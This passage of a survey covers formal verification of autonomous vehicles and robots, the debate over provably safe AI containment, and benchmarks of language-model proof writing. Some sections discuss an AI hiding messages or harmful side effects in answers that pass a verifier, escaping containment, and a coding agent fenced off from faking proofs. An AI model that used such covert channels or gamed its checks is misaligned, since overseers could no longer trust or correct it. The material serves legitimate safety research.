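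The model also uses real numbers, which a processor can only approximate. VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval whose ends are 32-bit integers, and Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that the true value always lies inside. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the comparison x < x + y could be true or false, so the result is "unknown". The monitor treats this as a failed check and uses the safe fallback. Results too large for 32 bits become infinite instead of wrapping around, so the error that reversed the clamp controller's command could not occur here. CakeML's verified compiler produces the machine code.

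The list of things that must still be trusted is fairly short, and includes the proof checkers, some definitions that people translated by hand between proof assistants, and the solver for real arithmetic. The untrusted controller must not be able to alter the monitor's memory, a kind of guarantee that seL4 offers. Engineers also have to write the functions that read the sensors and drive the motors, and the proof assumes that the sensor function returns the true values.

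Bohrer and colleagues ran the monitors and controller on ordinary robot hardware. They found that 32-bit numbers were precise enough, given the limits of the physical sensors, and that the robot was slow enough to justify assuming it could stop instantly. This is evidence that the generated code is practical on a small machine, but it does not carry over to a car, which needs at least the braking model above.

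*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) used VeriPhy for a robot that follows arcs and straight lines between waypoints. It tested the monitors in the AirSim simulator with several controllers and a human driver. The simulated vehicles did not follow the ideal curves exactly, but the tolerances in the proof were wide enough to make the monitors usable. The guarantee still depended on an unverified planner to supply collision-free waypoints, and the paper left tests on real robots to future work. Rose Bohrer later rebuilt the method on a different logical basis to make it more robust and extend it to more models, according to WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*.

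### Evidence that the lane is clear

VeriPhy's monitor uses the distance it receives without checking it. On a road, software has to work out that distance from cameras or LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Jackson and colleagues argue that this perception software is more complicated and error-prone than the controller, so verifying only the controller leaves the weakest part unverified.

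One established design pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. The Boeing 777, for example, has a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the range of the earlier design. But if both controllers use the same perception software and it misses a pedestrian, both will act as though the pedestrian weren't there.

Giving the monitor its own simple perception does not work well either. In falling snow, a LiDAR receives reflections from snowflakes, so a monitor that brakes when 10 percent of the points are close will brake on an empty road. If the threshold is 90 percent, the monitor may let the car hit a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles is much harder to verify.

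Jackson and colleagues' solution is to make the large controller supply evidence, much as an untrusted author supplies a proof to a proof checker. The controller can use any algorithm to filter out the snow. It then sends the monitor a certificate, which is a selection of LiDAR points meant to show that the lane ahead is clear. The sensor signs each point, so the controller can leave points out but cannot add fake ones.

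The monitor checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points reach across the whole lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small. If no horizontal gap exceeds 10 centimetres, for example, any object within the stopping distance that is wider than 10 centimetres and tall enough to span the vertical gaps would have blocked at least one laser beam and produced a point that was too close. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and discards the branch's points, the missing points leave a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

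They tried this on a model car at one-tenth scale, with paper confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the road with confetti but rejected it when the controller wrongly filtered out the cables. A second, unproved monitor compared claimed lane lines with the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several lane-detection errors.

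The LiDAR monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, almost 70 times as many. But 2,064 of the controller's lines are in general-purpose libraries, and only 98 generate the certificate. The controller uses no machine learning, though, and a more realistic one would be far larger, while the monitor could stay the same size.

Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor correct by hand, with Hoare-style annotations, so no machine has checked that proof. They did use the solver Z3 to check the argument about gaps, for rows of 3 to 99 points. The model car ran an earlier version of the code, which they describe as functionally equivalent.

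The published specification is missing a check. A certificate contains a list of rows of points and a separate list of the rows' heights, but nothing requires the two lists to have the same length. A certificate with no points and just two heights, one at the top of the lane and one at the bottom, passes every check. The code implements this specification correctly, so the hand proof about the code still holds. But the argument that passing the checks guarantees a clear lane fails, because it overlooks the case where the list of rows is empty. Requiring the lists to have equal length would fix this, and a machine-checked proof of the whole argument would probably have exposed the mistake.

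Even a repaired monitor depends on a working LiDAR, a stopping distance that is right for the road, and the correct location of the car's lane. A thin pole or a slanting cable can fit between the LiDAR points, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. The controller must also supply sensor readings that justify its actions, which may be impossible for a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

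### Certified plans for tight spaces

A planner can submit a whole route for checking instead of a single action. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes GeoDiff, a planner for robots that must pass through a doorway, turn and stop in a small space. A separate verifier accepts a plan only if the robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles, the robot can brake safely along the way, and every position where it might finally stop lies inside the goal. For example, if the goal has a radius of 5 centimetres and the robot may stop up to 3 centimetres from its intended stopping point, that point must be within 2 centimetres of the goal's centre.

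When a plan fails only because of where it ends, GeoDiff shifts the last stretch and submits the plan again. It also saves time by reusing geometric calculations that several candidate plans share. On 139 tasks derived from floor plans, with a goal tolerance of 5 centimetres and 15 seconds for each task, it certified 61 plans, compared with 44 for a version without either feature.

Finding a route is much easier than certifying one. An existing planner found routes for 119 of the same tasks, but only 13 received certificates after conversion to GeoDiff's format. The other routes may still be safe, because the conversion may have spoiled a good route or the time may have run out. Even with GeoDiff, a robot that moved only with a certificate would have stayed where it was in more than half of the tasks.

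How many plans pass depends partly on how the verifier treats errors. If a map error shifts both the robot and a wall by 30 centimetres in the same direction, the gap between them stays the same. If there are also separate errors of 8 and 7 centimetres, GeoDiff subtracts only those from a one-metre gap, leaving 85 centimetres. A verifier that treated the two shifts as unrelated would also subtract 30 centimetres for each, leaving 25. The larger figure is safe only if both shifts have the same cause, which is one of the theorem's assumptions.

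The other assumptions are that the map includes all occupied space for as long as the plan lasts, that the robot tracks the plan and brakes within stated limits, and that the verifier's calculations are sound. Zheng and colleagues have no machine-checked proof that the verifier is sound.

They also ran simulations in which a tracking program followed the certified routes. The simulated robot collided twice in 710 runs, both times on the same task with added disturbances. The tracking program had received the route but not all the instructions for executing it, so the certificate did not apply to what the robot did. Here the gap was in software, between the plan the verifier accepted and the program that moved the robot.

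### Allowing for errors in perception

Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a different approach to perception, taken by the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues. They assume that they could guarantee safety if the vehicle perceived its surroundings perfectly. They then determine how much error the perception software introduces and specify a range for it, called a perception contract. The group proved that the vehicle will be safe if the error stays within the range and the range is accurate enough. The contract has the form of a postcondition for the perception software, and does not require explaining how a neural network reaches its answers.

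In the braking example, suppose the contract allows errors of up to 3 metres in distance and 1 m/s in speed. A car that measures its speed as 20 m/s must then plan for 21 m/s, which raises the required distance from 42.8 to 47.1 metres. It must also subtract 3 metres from any distance it measures, so it can accelerate only if it measures at least 50.1 metres.

Proving that the controller is safe under the contract is ordinary mathematics, but Mitra's group offers only a much weaker, statistical guarantee that the network satisfies the contract. At ten camera frames per second, a network that satisfied its contract in 99.9 percent of frames would violate it about 36 times an hour. Many of these violations would be harmless single frames, but fog or low sun could cause a long series of them, just when the car needed accurate distances. A statistical guarantee also applies only to conditions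 like those in the sample. And if the network fails to detect an obstacle at all, there is no measured distance for the error band to surround.

Nautilus reported in February 2024 that the company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing had found in simulations that the method improved an aeroplane's alignment before landing, and planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing thought that estimating the uncertainty was one of the biggest challenges, because most errors come from things people wrongly think they know. These accounts of early tests come from people involved in them, so they are better evidence of industrial interest than of safety.

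### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also try to prove something about the network itself. Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. Once we fix which units are positive and which are zero, the network is a linear function, and a solver can easily check a property of it. But the number of cases to check doubles with each unit, which makes the proof difficult.

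Bounds on the inputs eliminate many cases. If a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, the sum is always between 1 and 4, so the solver can ignore the case in which the unit gives zero. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, used this kind of case splitting on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Without shortcuts, each network would have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

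Such a network has a handful of inputs with clear meanings, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, so people can state useful properties. For example, a property might be that the network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. A proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range. It still assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft correctly and that following the advice is enough to avoid a collision.

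With camera images, researchers usually settle for local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel of a particular image changes by no more than a small amount. This rules out some deliberate attacks. But a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow can also satisfy the property, which covers only small changes to the chosen images. Seeing the same pedestrian from another angle changes the image far more than the property allows.

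Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that solvers such as Reluplex were promising but that nobody had shown them to work on industrial applications. Faster solvers and hardware can weaken that objection, but not their other one, that it is unclear what anyone would want to prove about a perception system.

A neural network can also replace the equations in a motion proof. Zheng and colleagues cite NeuralPARC, a 2025 method for guiding a vehicle through narrow gaps when nobody has equations for its motion. It analyses which positions the network predicts the vehicle can reach. The proof then depends on the assumption that the network predicts the real vehicle's motion to within a known error.

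### Choosing correctly on the basis of beliefs

Even with a safe controller and a certified route, the decision layer could send the vehicle somewhere it shouldn't go. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster have applied model checking to agents whose decisions follow explicit rules. Such an agent has beliefs, goals, and plans that specify what to do when it holds certain beliefs. A model checker explores every combination of beliefs the agent might receive and every choice it could then make.

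Consider a delivery drone with two rules. If it believes that its battery is low, it lands, and if it believes that someone is underneath, it flies on. Its designers want to prove that

whenever the agent believes that someone is underneath, it does not choose to land

With two yes-or-no beliefs there are four combinations, and the checker finds the one in which both beliefs are true. The rules then conflict, and if the drone tries the battery rule first, it lands on the person. A test flight might easily miss this combination. The designers can give the second rule priority, and the property then holds in all four cases. (The drone may now run out of power and fall, which the property does not forbid.)

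The theorem is about what the agent chooses, given what it believes. Fisher, Dennis and Webster restrict it deliberately, because no one can prove that an agent's choices will always have the right effects in a world that nobody can model completely. The restricted theorem could still help investigators after an accident. They could rule out a faulty decision rule and concentrate on the sensors, provided the drone ran the program that the checker had examined. But if the camera software misses the person, the drone can land on them without violating the theorem.

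The method also requires decision rules that a checker can explore. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that model checking scales poorly when a model includes real-valued quantities such as speed. If a trained network makes the decisions, the checker has no list of plans to examine, so engineers have to add an external monitor that checks each action before it takes effect.

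## The dispute over proofs as a safeguard against advanced AI

Some researchers want to put a similar check between advanced AI systems and everything those systems could use to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest proposal of this kind in *Provably safe systems*. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expected eventually to surpass the best humans at hacking, planning attacks and manipulating people. No such system exists yet to test the proposal against, so both sides rely mostly on arguments and forecasts.

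### An adversary that finds every flaw

Their argument has roughly six premises:

1. If nobody could ever prove that a system has some safety property, then there is a way to violate that property.
2. A sufficiently capable AI that is malicious, or that a malicious person controls, may well find it.
3. No AI can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible, however intelligent it is.
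4. People can check a proof cheaply without trusting its author.
5. AI will soon write verified programs, with their proofs, quickly and on a large scale.
6. People can describe the relevant machines, and the harm they want to prevent, precisely enough for a proof to apply.

Some advocates of safety proofs conclude that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry such proofs, and that this is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe.

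The claim that an unprovable property must be violable rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a property can't be proved, it fails in at least one such situation. But the real system may never get into that situation. If the axioms in the braking example don't describe the car's brakes, nobody can prove that the car will stop in time, even if the brakes are excellent.

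Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. Their claim is correct in principle for a fully described computer, since a list of every reachable state would be a proof, but the list may be too long to produce.

They also consider a system that is safe although nobody has written down the proof. People would then have to rely on other evidence of its safety, which a clever adversary could manipulate. This is a good reason to want an explicit proof, but it doesn't show that the proof would be about the right thing.

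### Programs that carry their own proofs

In their design, each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, an idea that George Necula called proof-carrying code in the 1990s. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the check succeeds. Similar hardware would control drones, laboratory machines and the factories that make AI chips, and erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. People keep control of the specification, and AI helps them find omissions.

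Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about large neural networks, which they consider too messy. They would use networks to discover algorithms and then convert these into ordinary code. Either the network writes the code itself, or another AI extracts the algorithm from the trained network, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They admit that a network able to express all its knowledge as code might already have to be an AGI, in which case the method could arrive too late.

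They were optimistic about automated proof because splitting a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If there are 2ⁿ candidate proofs of length n, a proof of length 40 has about a trillion candidates, but two halves of length 20 have about two million in total. This works only if the prover picks a useful intermediate statement. They expected language models to be good at that, since programmers usually have an informal argument for why their code is correct, and the steps of that argument can guide the formal proof.

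Some of the goals they describe as easy to specify are harder than they look. One is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A system still meets that specification when an intruder logs in with a stolen password, or when an authorised user logs in because an AI has bribed or deceived them.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A verifier checks the AI's outputs before they can affect the world. It uses a world model, which predicts the effects of each output, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, summarises and defends the design.

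Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid that puts 80 megawatts on a line rated for 100. The world model allows for any increase of up to 15 megawatts instead of predicting demand exactly. The worst case is 95, so the verifier accepts the schedule. If the model allowed for 25 extra megawatts, the worst case would be 105 and the verifier would reject it, even though the real load might never exceed 85. The co-author calls such a model a sound overapproximation, which follows Blanchard's rule that a model may include too much but must not leave anything out.

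The guarantee can be weaker than a yes-or-no proof. It may be a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that provably approaches the right value as the computation continues. But a probability can mislead when there is an adversary. If a random attack succeeds one time in a hundred, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who can choose the right conditions needs only one attempt. A useful limit must therefore hold for every choice the adversary could make. The co-author's proposal allows for this because its models can leave some quantities completely open instead of assigning them probabilities.

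Proofs about the distant future are especially hard, so the co-author suggests verifying only a short period at a time. An advanced controller is allowed to act as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. If the advanced controller's next steps would make that impossible, the backup takes over. The braking condition for cars works the same way.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme called Safeguarded AI based on similar ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) justifies the programme by pointing to the weaknesses of methods that try to make existing AI models safer without changing their basic structure. ARIA accepts that these methods bring incremental benefits but claims that they cannot ensure safety, even in combination. If ARIA is right, there is good reason to fund research on alternatives, but that doesn't show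 that this one will work.

### Bridges, springs and memory chips

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the most detailed case against both proposals, and Omohundro answered much of it. Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, so they can cover at best a rough approximation of what an AI does in the physical world, and only for short periods. This applies Fetzer's distinction between programs and machines to a much more ambitious plan. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to exclude certain faults in its software, but nobody had proved that it would land safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way.

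Omohundro replied that people trust millions of bridges, which rarely fall. Engineers have precise rules for designing them and know when their equations hold. Someone could write these rules in Lean, and an AI that designed a bridge could then supply a proof that it had followed them. That would be useful, but the rules work partly because the engineers using them want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer could search for a bridge that obeys every rule but collapses because of something the rules omit. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and also wants formal models of the possible attacks.

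One of Omohundro's own examples shows how difficult this is. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about the chip's digital logic cannot exclude this, because in a model of that logic, reading one cell never changes another. Omohundro would add the chip's electrical behaviour to the model. But people can only include an effect if they know it matters, and an AI clever enough to find every flaw in an unproved system could also search for effects that the model leaves out. His co-author limits the proposal to AI that cannot discover new physical principles by computation alone, but Rowhammer required no new physics.

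Dickson also objects that an exact prediction requires complete data about the starting conditions, which nobody could collect for something like a human body. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because a safety proof rarely needs an exact prediction. Omohundro points to the energy of a mass on a spring. If friction and outside forces are absent, the energy stays constant, so a mass with at most 2 joules on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre can never be further from its resting point than

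√(2 × 2 / 100) = 0.2 metres

whatever its initial position and speed. The corridor robot's proof also works without exact data. Both depend on finding a simple quantity that limits everything the system can do. Nobody has found one for the effect of a conversation on a person's beliefs, and the co-author concedes that the method does not suit chatbots.

### What it means to prove that DNA is safe

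The next limitation Dickson raises is that some threats are too complicated to model, and DNA synthesis has become the standard example. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They want provable safeguards at every stage, including design software that produces only molecules "provably safe for humans" and synthesis machines that require a proof of safety before they operate.

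Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticises this approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. It would also need quantum chemistry far beyond anything now possible. Dickson similarly argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years.

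The defenders answer that a narrower property would be enough, but they propose different ones. The co-author would compare every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 20 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surface, there would be a manageable 60,000 pairs. But the model would have to catch every dangerous interaction, and the co-author acknowledges that the complete scheme is too hard for current technology. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and because it covers only entry into human cells, it could pass a sequence for a toxin or a crop disease.

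Omohundro's answer requires no biology in the proof. A government database or a committee of experts would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and synthesis machines would refuse any sequence without a signature. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software enforces this rule, and smallpox would not be approved. This is a much better proposal than asking for a proof that a molecule is harmless. But the committee must still decide which sequences are harmful, and if it approves a dangerous one by mistake, the machine can make it without violating the proven rule.

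### Whether the proof describes this machine

A buyer could check the proof for such a synthesis machine and still not know whether the physical machine matches it. Dickson argues that someone would have to keep inspecting the circuits for manufacturing defects and hidden back doors. He adds that a user who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot confirm that the company's servers are running the program the proof covers.

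*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic authentication, using special hardware that authenticates the system it belongs to. This can answer the question about the chatbot if users trust the hardware, but not the question about the circuits, because a chip with a back door can sign messages just as well as one without. Omohundro would add tamper sensors and trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection and compliant hardware among their unsolved challenge problems, so Dickson's objection here largely matches their research agenda.

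### Keeping an AI in a container

A paper by Alfonseca and colleagues argues that nobody can guarantee mathematically that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. Maurer's answer to the argument from undecidability applies here as well. A container need not decide whether every possible program is safe if it can refuse any program or action that arrives without a proof. The paper can still seem to threaten the whole idea of containment, and CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, observes that many popular accounts took it to rule out designing complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were true, researchers would have to abandon much of formal verification too.

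An AI in a sound container is useful only if it can send out answers, and it could hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes every check. The co-author suggests demanding a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 power-grid schedules satisfy the specification, the AI's choice among them can convey ten bits. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so designers would have to add rules until only one remained. They could require the cheapest schedule, for example, but proving that a schedule is the cheapest is usually much harder than proving that it is safe. The co-author would also accept a limit on how much information the answer can convey, instead of requiring a unique answer.

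Some advocates want AI to produce verified software tools instead of acting for itself. Hatfield-Dodds likes the tools but doubts that people would keep AI in that role. He points out that somebody will ask the AI which action a robot should take next and repeat the question in a loop, which is enough to turn a tool into an agent. He also expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks, so companies would continue to use unverified models for them. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this by requiring every maker of powerful hardware to enforce the proof requirement, a plan that depends on worldwide political agreement.

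### Four different claims

Tegmark and Omohundro write that people who want an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Each requirement needs a different kind of proof, because lying concerns the AI's own behaviour, escape concerns its container, and bioweapons concern the effects of its answers on the world. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one kind of proof as evidence for another.

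| Claim | What the proof needs | Positions | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software lacks certain faults | The code and an exact specification | Both sides support this work | The proofs of seL4 and CompCert |
| The container holds | Access rules, and hardware that matches its model | Advocates expect provable hardware; Dickson expects continual inspection | seL4's isolation theorems |
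| The AI behaves as intended | A definition of good behaviour and a way to analyse the AI | Tegmark and Omohundro would replace neural networks with code; Hatfield-Dodds considers the networks' weights intractable | Proofs about small networks with a few clear inputs |
| The world stays safe | A model of everything the AI might affect | Most of the dispute is here | Proofs about simple models of motion |

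Hatfield-Dodds bases his claim about weights on the size of language models, since even a small one has billions of parameters, and on rounding errors in their arithmetic. Size is the stronger point, because VeriPhy's intervals show that a proof can account for rounding in a small program. Neither is an objection to Dalrymple's design, which checks an AI's outputs and doesn't need to analyse its weights.

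His other objection does apply to that design. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather study specific threats directly. The co-author replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can examine them. That is an advantage, though people can read a wrong assumption many times without noticing the error.

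The last claim in the table can be impossible to prove even when it involves no physics or biology. Suppose an agent is allowed to send queries to database servers on the internet. Engineers could prove that it sends only well-formed queries, but they could not prove that such a query would never trigger an unknown bug in a server, because they would need the code of every server.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Hatfield-Dodds supports AI-written verified software as one part of a portfolio of methods, and the co-author also argues for a portfolio and denies that proofs can solve every AI risk. Dickson expects verification to keep improving the safety of cars, drones and infrastructure. Omohundro has said that his main concern is protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He also accepts that designers cannot prevent every physical failure and can only limit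 its likelihood and damage. This position is considerably more modest than the 2023 paper's claim that compliant hardware would make violations physically impossible.

### The forecasts in 2026

Dickson's remaining objection was about timing. He accepted that AI would help with proofs but saw little sign that it would help with models and specifications. He thought that only a superintelligence, if any AI, could give major help with verified solutions to the most serious threats, and that by then it would be too late. Omohundro agreed that timing was the biggest challenge. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026.

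Results at the time gave the optimists some support. Tegmark and Omohundro cited systems that proved 56.5 percent of a library of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and 82.6 percent in 2022. The co-author reported that success on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent within a year. These results were only indirect evidence about software, because they came from mathematics, where problems are stated exactly.

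By 2026, AI agents had written lean-zip and several of Philipp's certificate checkers and proved them correct, so the forecast that AI would prove useful programs correct has come true, at least for small programs with clear specifications. But these agents are neural networks, and the plan to convert such networks into verified code has produced nothing comparable.

The claim that an AI cannot fake a proof still holds in logic, but it has also been weakened in practice, because two proof checkers accepted the forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A very small checker leaves less room for bugs, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for MetaMath with only 300 lines. Still, a safeguard against a superhuman adversary cannot rely on people finding the bugs before the adversary does.

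*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also predicts that verified software could end the contest between hackers and defenders. But an AI can search for flaws in the unverified code and the assumptions around a proof, which is where the bugs in Verdi and seL4 were. If proofs became easy to produce, engineers could verify more of that surrounding code, and this is probably the most realistic part of the optimists' case.

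AI has made less progress with models and specifications. Codex needed a lot of help with the incubator contracts, and Philipp's agents needed a lot with their definitions. The co-author expects AI assistants to draft world models and look for surprising consequences, while people audit the result. Engineers can compare a model of a power grid with measurements. Automated proof does not answer Dickson's doubts about human bodies and societies, because those doubts were never about how much work proofs take.

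## Benchmarks of proofs written by language models

Researchers can measure how much proof writing AI can take over by deleting the proof of a theorem that people have already proved and having a language model write a new one. A proof assistant checks each attempt, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Success rates have risen from below 10 percent to above 90 within a few years, but the tests used different theorems and gave the models different amounts of help.

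### How a model searches for a proof

After each tactic in a proof, Isabelle/HOL shows which goals remain. One of seL4's theorems concerns a function that swaps two capabilities:

{no dangling pointers, and each capability is valid in its new place} swap {no dangling pointers}

A dangling pointer is a reference to an object that no longer exists. The human proof has two main steps. The first replaces the function's name with its definition, which turns the goal into a statement about several smaller operations. The second repeatedly applies known lemmas about those operations and simplifies the result until nothing is left to prove.

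He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, gave this theorem to two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Both recognised that it came from seL4, but they misused the main tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages did not help. The researchers had more success with a much smaller model that proposes one step at a time, in a loop:

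1. The model reads the current goal and proposes 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle runs each one. If a step fails because it cites a nonexistent lemma, a program substitutes real lemmas with similar names and tries again.
3. Each successful step produces a new goal. Other tools discard goals that repeat earlier ones, and goals for which they find a counterexample, since a false statement has no proof.
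4. The program ranks the remaining goals and continues from the most promising, until a proof is complete or the budget runs out.

The third step can save a lot of work. For one theorem about integer overflow, the model proposed 8,445 proof steps. About 44 percent led to duplicate goals, and 52 percent of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, which left roughly 2,250.

The ranking uses the probability that the model assigns to each step. A goal's score is the average logarithm of the probabilities on the path to it. Suppose one step with probability 0.2 leads to goal A, and three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 lead to goal B. The scores are

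A: ln 0.2 = −1.61

B: (ln 0.5 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.3)/3 = −0.94

The search continues from B, even though the whole path to B has a probability of only 0.06. If the program added the logarithms without averaging them, it would favour short paths and rarely get far into a long proof.

When the search fails, the program passes the 16 best goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends goals to automatic solvers. The small model also needs training on seL4's own proofs. Without this training, the search found no proofs with Mistral-7B. After training on about 182,000 proof steps, the same model proved 59.8 percent of the theorems without Sledgehammer.

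### Results on seL4's theorems

Earlier systems mostly had a model write the whole proof at once. In the FVEL project, a small model trained on seL4 proofs solved 88 of 1,077 theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier result on seL4 was from a study called Selene, in which GPT-4 proved 27.06 percent of 340 theorems. The paper's own system, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses a step-by-step search without training a model. Its program finds earlier proofs in which the goals changed in a similar way, and shows the model their pattern of tactics with the lemma names removed.

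| System | Theorems tested | Proved | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVEL | 1,077 | 8.2% | A trained small model writes the whole proof |
| Selene | 340 | 27.1% | GPT-4 writes the whole proof |
| AutoReal | 660 | 51.7% | A trained small model writes the whole proof, with up to 256 attempts |
| PROMISE | 223 | 53.8% | An untrained small model searches step by step, guided by similar proofs |
| He and colleagues | about 2,790 | 77.6% | A trained small model searches step by step, with Sledgehammer as a last resort |

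These results can't be compared directly to measure progress over time, because the theorem sets differ greatly in difficulty. Selene's method proved 27 percent of its original theorems, but only 5.6 percent when He and colleagues ran it on their set with a newer model, GPT-4o. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt the method, ran it with GPT-4.1 on 200 of their theorems and got 38.5 percent. Their own program proved 62.5 percent of the same 200 with the older GPT-3.5 and only 51 percent with GPT-4.1, so the scores reflect the search program as well as the model. Sledgehammer, without a language model, proved 40.3 percent of He and colleagues' set.

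AutoReal's model also received the definitions and lemmas that appear in the human proof, which an engineer writing a new proof would have to find. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved 54 percent with this help, while a version without it proved 23 percent. AutoReal's overall rate of 37 percent also depends on the number of attempts, which was five per theorem.

The 77.6 percent rate excludes theorems that were no longer valid. He and colleagues count 2,167 proofs, but their failure analysis lists 692 unsolved theorems, which would make the rate 75.8 percent. This discrepancy is minor compared with the effect of proof length. The theorems the system solved have human proofs that average less than three lines and make up only 36.2 percent of the lines of human proof in the whole set. The system solved about a fifth of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines.

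He and colleagues also estimate that their system saves 79.8 percent of the effort of writing proofs. The estimate gives every theorem the same weight, so a one-line proof counts as much as a fifty-line one. The share of proof lines is a better guide to the labour saved. Theorems the system proved alone account for 77.6 of the 79.8 points. Even when given the first 90 percent of each human proof, the system completed only 86 percent of the proofs.

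### Whole lemmas for an ordinary coding agent

In these systems, a program written by experts decides how to search. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) leaves that decision to Claude Code, a general programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent receives one lemma, reads the surrounding files and writes a complete proof, which Rocq then checks. If the proof fails, a control program returns the error message, its line number and the goal that remained at that point. The agent can see its earlier attempts and can revise the proof up to 30 times.

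For example, the agent might try to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", but wrongly use P to prove Q in the last step. The control program would identify that step and report that Q is still unproved.

It also blocks several ways of cheating. The agent may not use the command that makes Rocq accept an unfinished proof, assume the result as an axiom, or remove a lemma from the file. It had no access to the internet or to earlier versions of the files, where it could have found the deleted proofs.

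The main test was Iris, a framework in Rocq for verifying concurrent programs, whose threads share memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. The lemma that needed the most retries took 28, and the whole run used about 380 hours of model time. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where an earlier special-purpose prover had proved barely one in eight. Kan and colleagues did not try seL4, so these results cannot be compared with those in the table.

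Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, compared the two approaches directly. They took 849 functions from eight Rust systems that people had verified with Verus, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. Each task contains everything the proof depends on, with an average of 498 lines of specification, and the human proofs average 54 lines. Some models worked under a special-purpose program that chose among more than 16 routines for different kinds of reasoning. The same models also worked as general coding agents with a short prompt and access to Verus:

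| Model | Special-purpose program | General coding agent | Cost per task as a general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 17% | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not reported | 94% | $13.70 |

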